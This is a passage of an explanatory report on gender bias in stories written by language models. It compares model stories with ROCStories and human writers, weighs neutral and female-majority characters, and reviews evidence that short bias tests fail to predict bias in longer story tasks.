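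The prompts also differ from ROCStories titles, because a request for a story about a nurse already carries a stereotype, while a title such as "The Test" does not. Length may matter too, since the stories in the occupation study averaged 1,388 words, which leaves far more room for describing looks than a ROCStories story of 44 tokens. The animal stories are the closest in length, but talking animals would have broken the ROCStories rule that stories be realistic.

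Different rules for assigning gender would also produce different counts from the same story. The story in which Tina cooks spaghetti has a female protagonist whether gender is assigned by name or by pronoun. Counting all the gendered words in the paraphrase would make the story 70% female, because three of the ten refer to the boyfriend. If Tina told the story herself and signed her name, a program that uses names would count her as a woman, but Huang and colleagues' rule would leave her gender unresolved.

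Researchers could easily run a direct comparison by giving several chat models the 9,796 test titles and the instructions that the ROCStories workers received, then analysing the stories with the same programs as in 2021. They should generate several stories for each title and report the share in the first person. No one appears to have done this. The experiment still wouldn't measure amplification, but it would show whether current models write about women more or less often than the crowdworkers did, and whether they portray women differently.

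### Neutral characters and a female majority

People disagree about whether neutral characters make stories fairer. Finkley and colleagues argue that neutral characters can make them less fair, because the models rarely wrote female characters but still wrote male ones. They compared the models with 1,327 people who had completed almost the same story for *The Pudding*, an online magazine. The animal was feminine in 13.4% of the people's stories and 2.2% of the models'.

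However, the human participants saw only the version with the river. The models' stories about the river are a fairer match:

| River stories | Human writers | Six models |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral or no pronoun | 46.7% | 65.6% |
| Masculine | 39.8% | 31.6% |
| Feminine | 13.4% | 2.8% |
| Masculine minus feminine (points) | 26.4 | 28.8 |
| Masculine animals per feminine one | 3.0 | 11.3 |

The models wrote about a fifth fewer masculine animals than people did, but almost four fifths fewer feminine ones. The difference between the number of masculine and feminine animals is only slightly larger than in the human stories, but the ratio of masculine to feminine is nearly four times as large. The ratio is more useful to anyone who wants girls to find characters like themselves, because it shows how rare feminine animals have become.

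There is also a reasonable case for neutrality. Calling a bear "it" avoids suggesting that adventures are for boys, and readers of any gender can identify with the bear. Some authors choose animal characters for this reason. Finkley and colleagues accept that neutral language can be desirable and can include people who are neither women nor men. But they doubt that the models' stories achieve this, since only two of the 23,800 used "they" for a single animal. They want developers to aim for a more equal mix of feminine, masculine, non-binary and ambiguous characters.

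Gender-neutral characters are therefore easier to defend when they replace male and female characters at the same rate. The fine-tuned GPT-2 also failed this test, because it lost a larger share of female protagonists than of male ones.

Chen and colleagues describe a female majority as a possible overcorrection that could misrepresent the workforce and create new stereotypes, such as the idea that women dominate certain jobs. They also acknowledge that it might challenge old stereotypes and make women more visible in fields where men are the majority. Fiction doesn't have to match employment statistics, and a story about a female mechanic doesn't mislead anyone about how many there are. Some readers may also welcome the change after centuries of stories mostly about men.

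Mickel and colleagues object that if a model describes women in stereotyped ways, writing about more women also produces more stereotyped descriptions. On this view, neither 50% nor 80% female characters is fair until the model portrays women better. This is the stronger objection because it does not require agreement on how many women there should be.

An equal number of female and male protagonists is a sensible default for everyday stories like those in ROCStories, since about half of the people in everyday life are women.

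### Short bias tests and longer stories

*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) found that the quick standard bias tests a developer might use instead of generating thousands of stories did not identify the least biased model in more realistic tasks. The study compared three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM.

The short tests used single sentences. One measured how likely the model was to follow "accountant is" with a male or female word. In another, the model had to decide whether "he" or "she" in a sentence referred to a physician or a secretary. The realistic tasks were to write bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a certain job, profiles of imaginary users of a product, and short texts for people learning English.

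Lum and colleagues used three measures. For each of O occupations, let p(m) and p(f) be the probabilities of a male and a female character:

- skew = (1/O) × Σ [p(m) − p(f)]
- distance from neutrality = (1/O) × Σ |p(m) − p(f)|
- stereotype = the average of p(s) − p(a), where s is the gender that fits the stereotype of the job and a is the other gender

A model can look unbiased on one measure and extremely biased on another. Suppose a model writes only about nurses and mechanics. If every nurse is a woman and every mechanic is a man, the skew is 0, but the distance from neutrality and the stereotype score are both 1. If every character is a woman, the skew is −1, the distance from neutrality is 1 and the stereotype score is 0.

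Among the Llama 2 models, the 13-billion-parameter version was the least biased on all three short tests. Across the three measures and three realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons, while choosing one of the three models at random would identify the least biased one three times on average. The results for Flan-PaLM were similar. Seven models are too few to prove that short tests are useless, but Lum and colleagues likewise conclude in the 2025 published version that there may not yet be evidence that standard tests predict bias in real use.

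Results also differed between the realistic tasks, so even a careful test on bedtime stories may not predict bias elsewhere. Details of the prompt can also matter. In *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi*, Kumar, Gautam and colleagues (2026) had six models write as working people in India with different personalities. Personas with traits such as narcissism tended to use more gender-stereotyped language than those with socially desirable traits, although this varied between models and languages.

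Lum and colleagues did not examine CrowS-Pairs, the sentence test whose writers were partly inspired by ROCStories. But it also compares probabilities within short sentences, so a good score on it gives little reason to expect balanced five-sentence stories. To learn how a model writes about women in such stories, a developer has to generate some and measure how often women appear and how the stories portray them.
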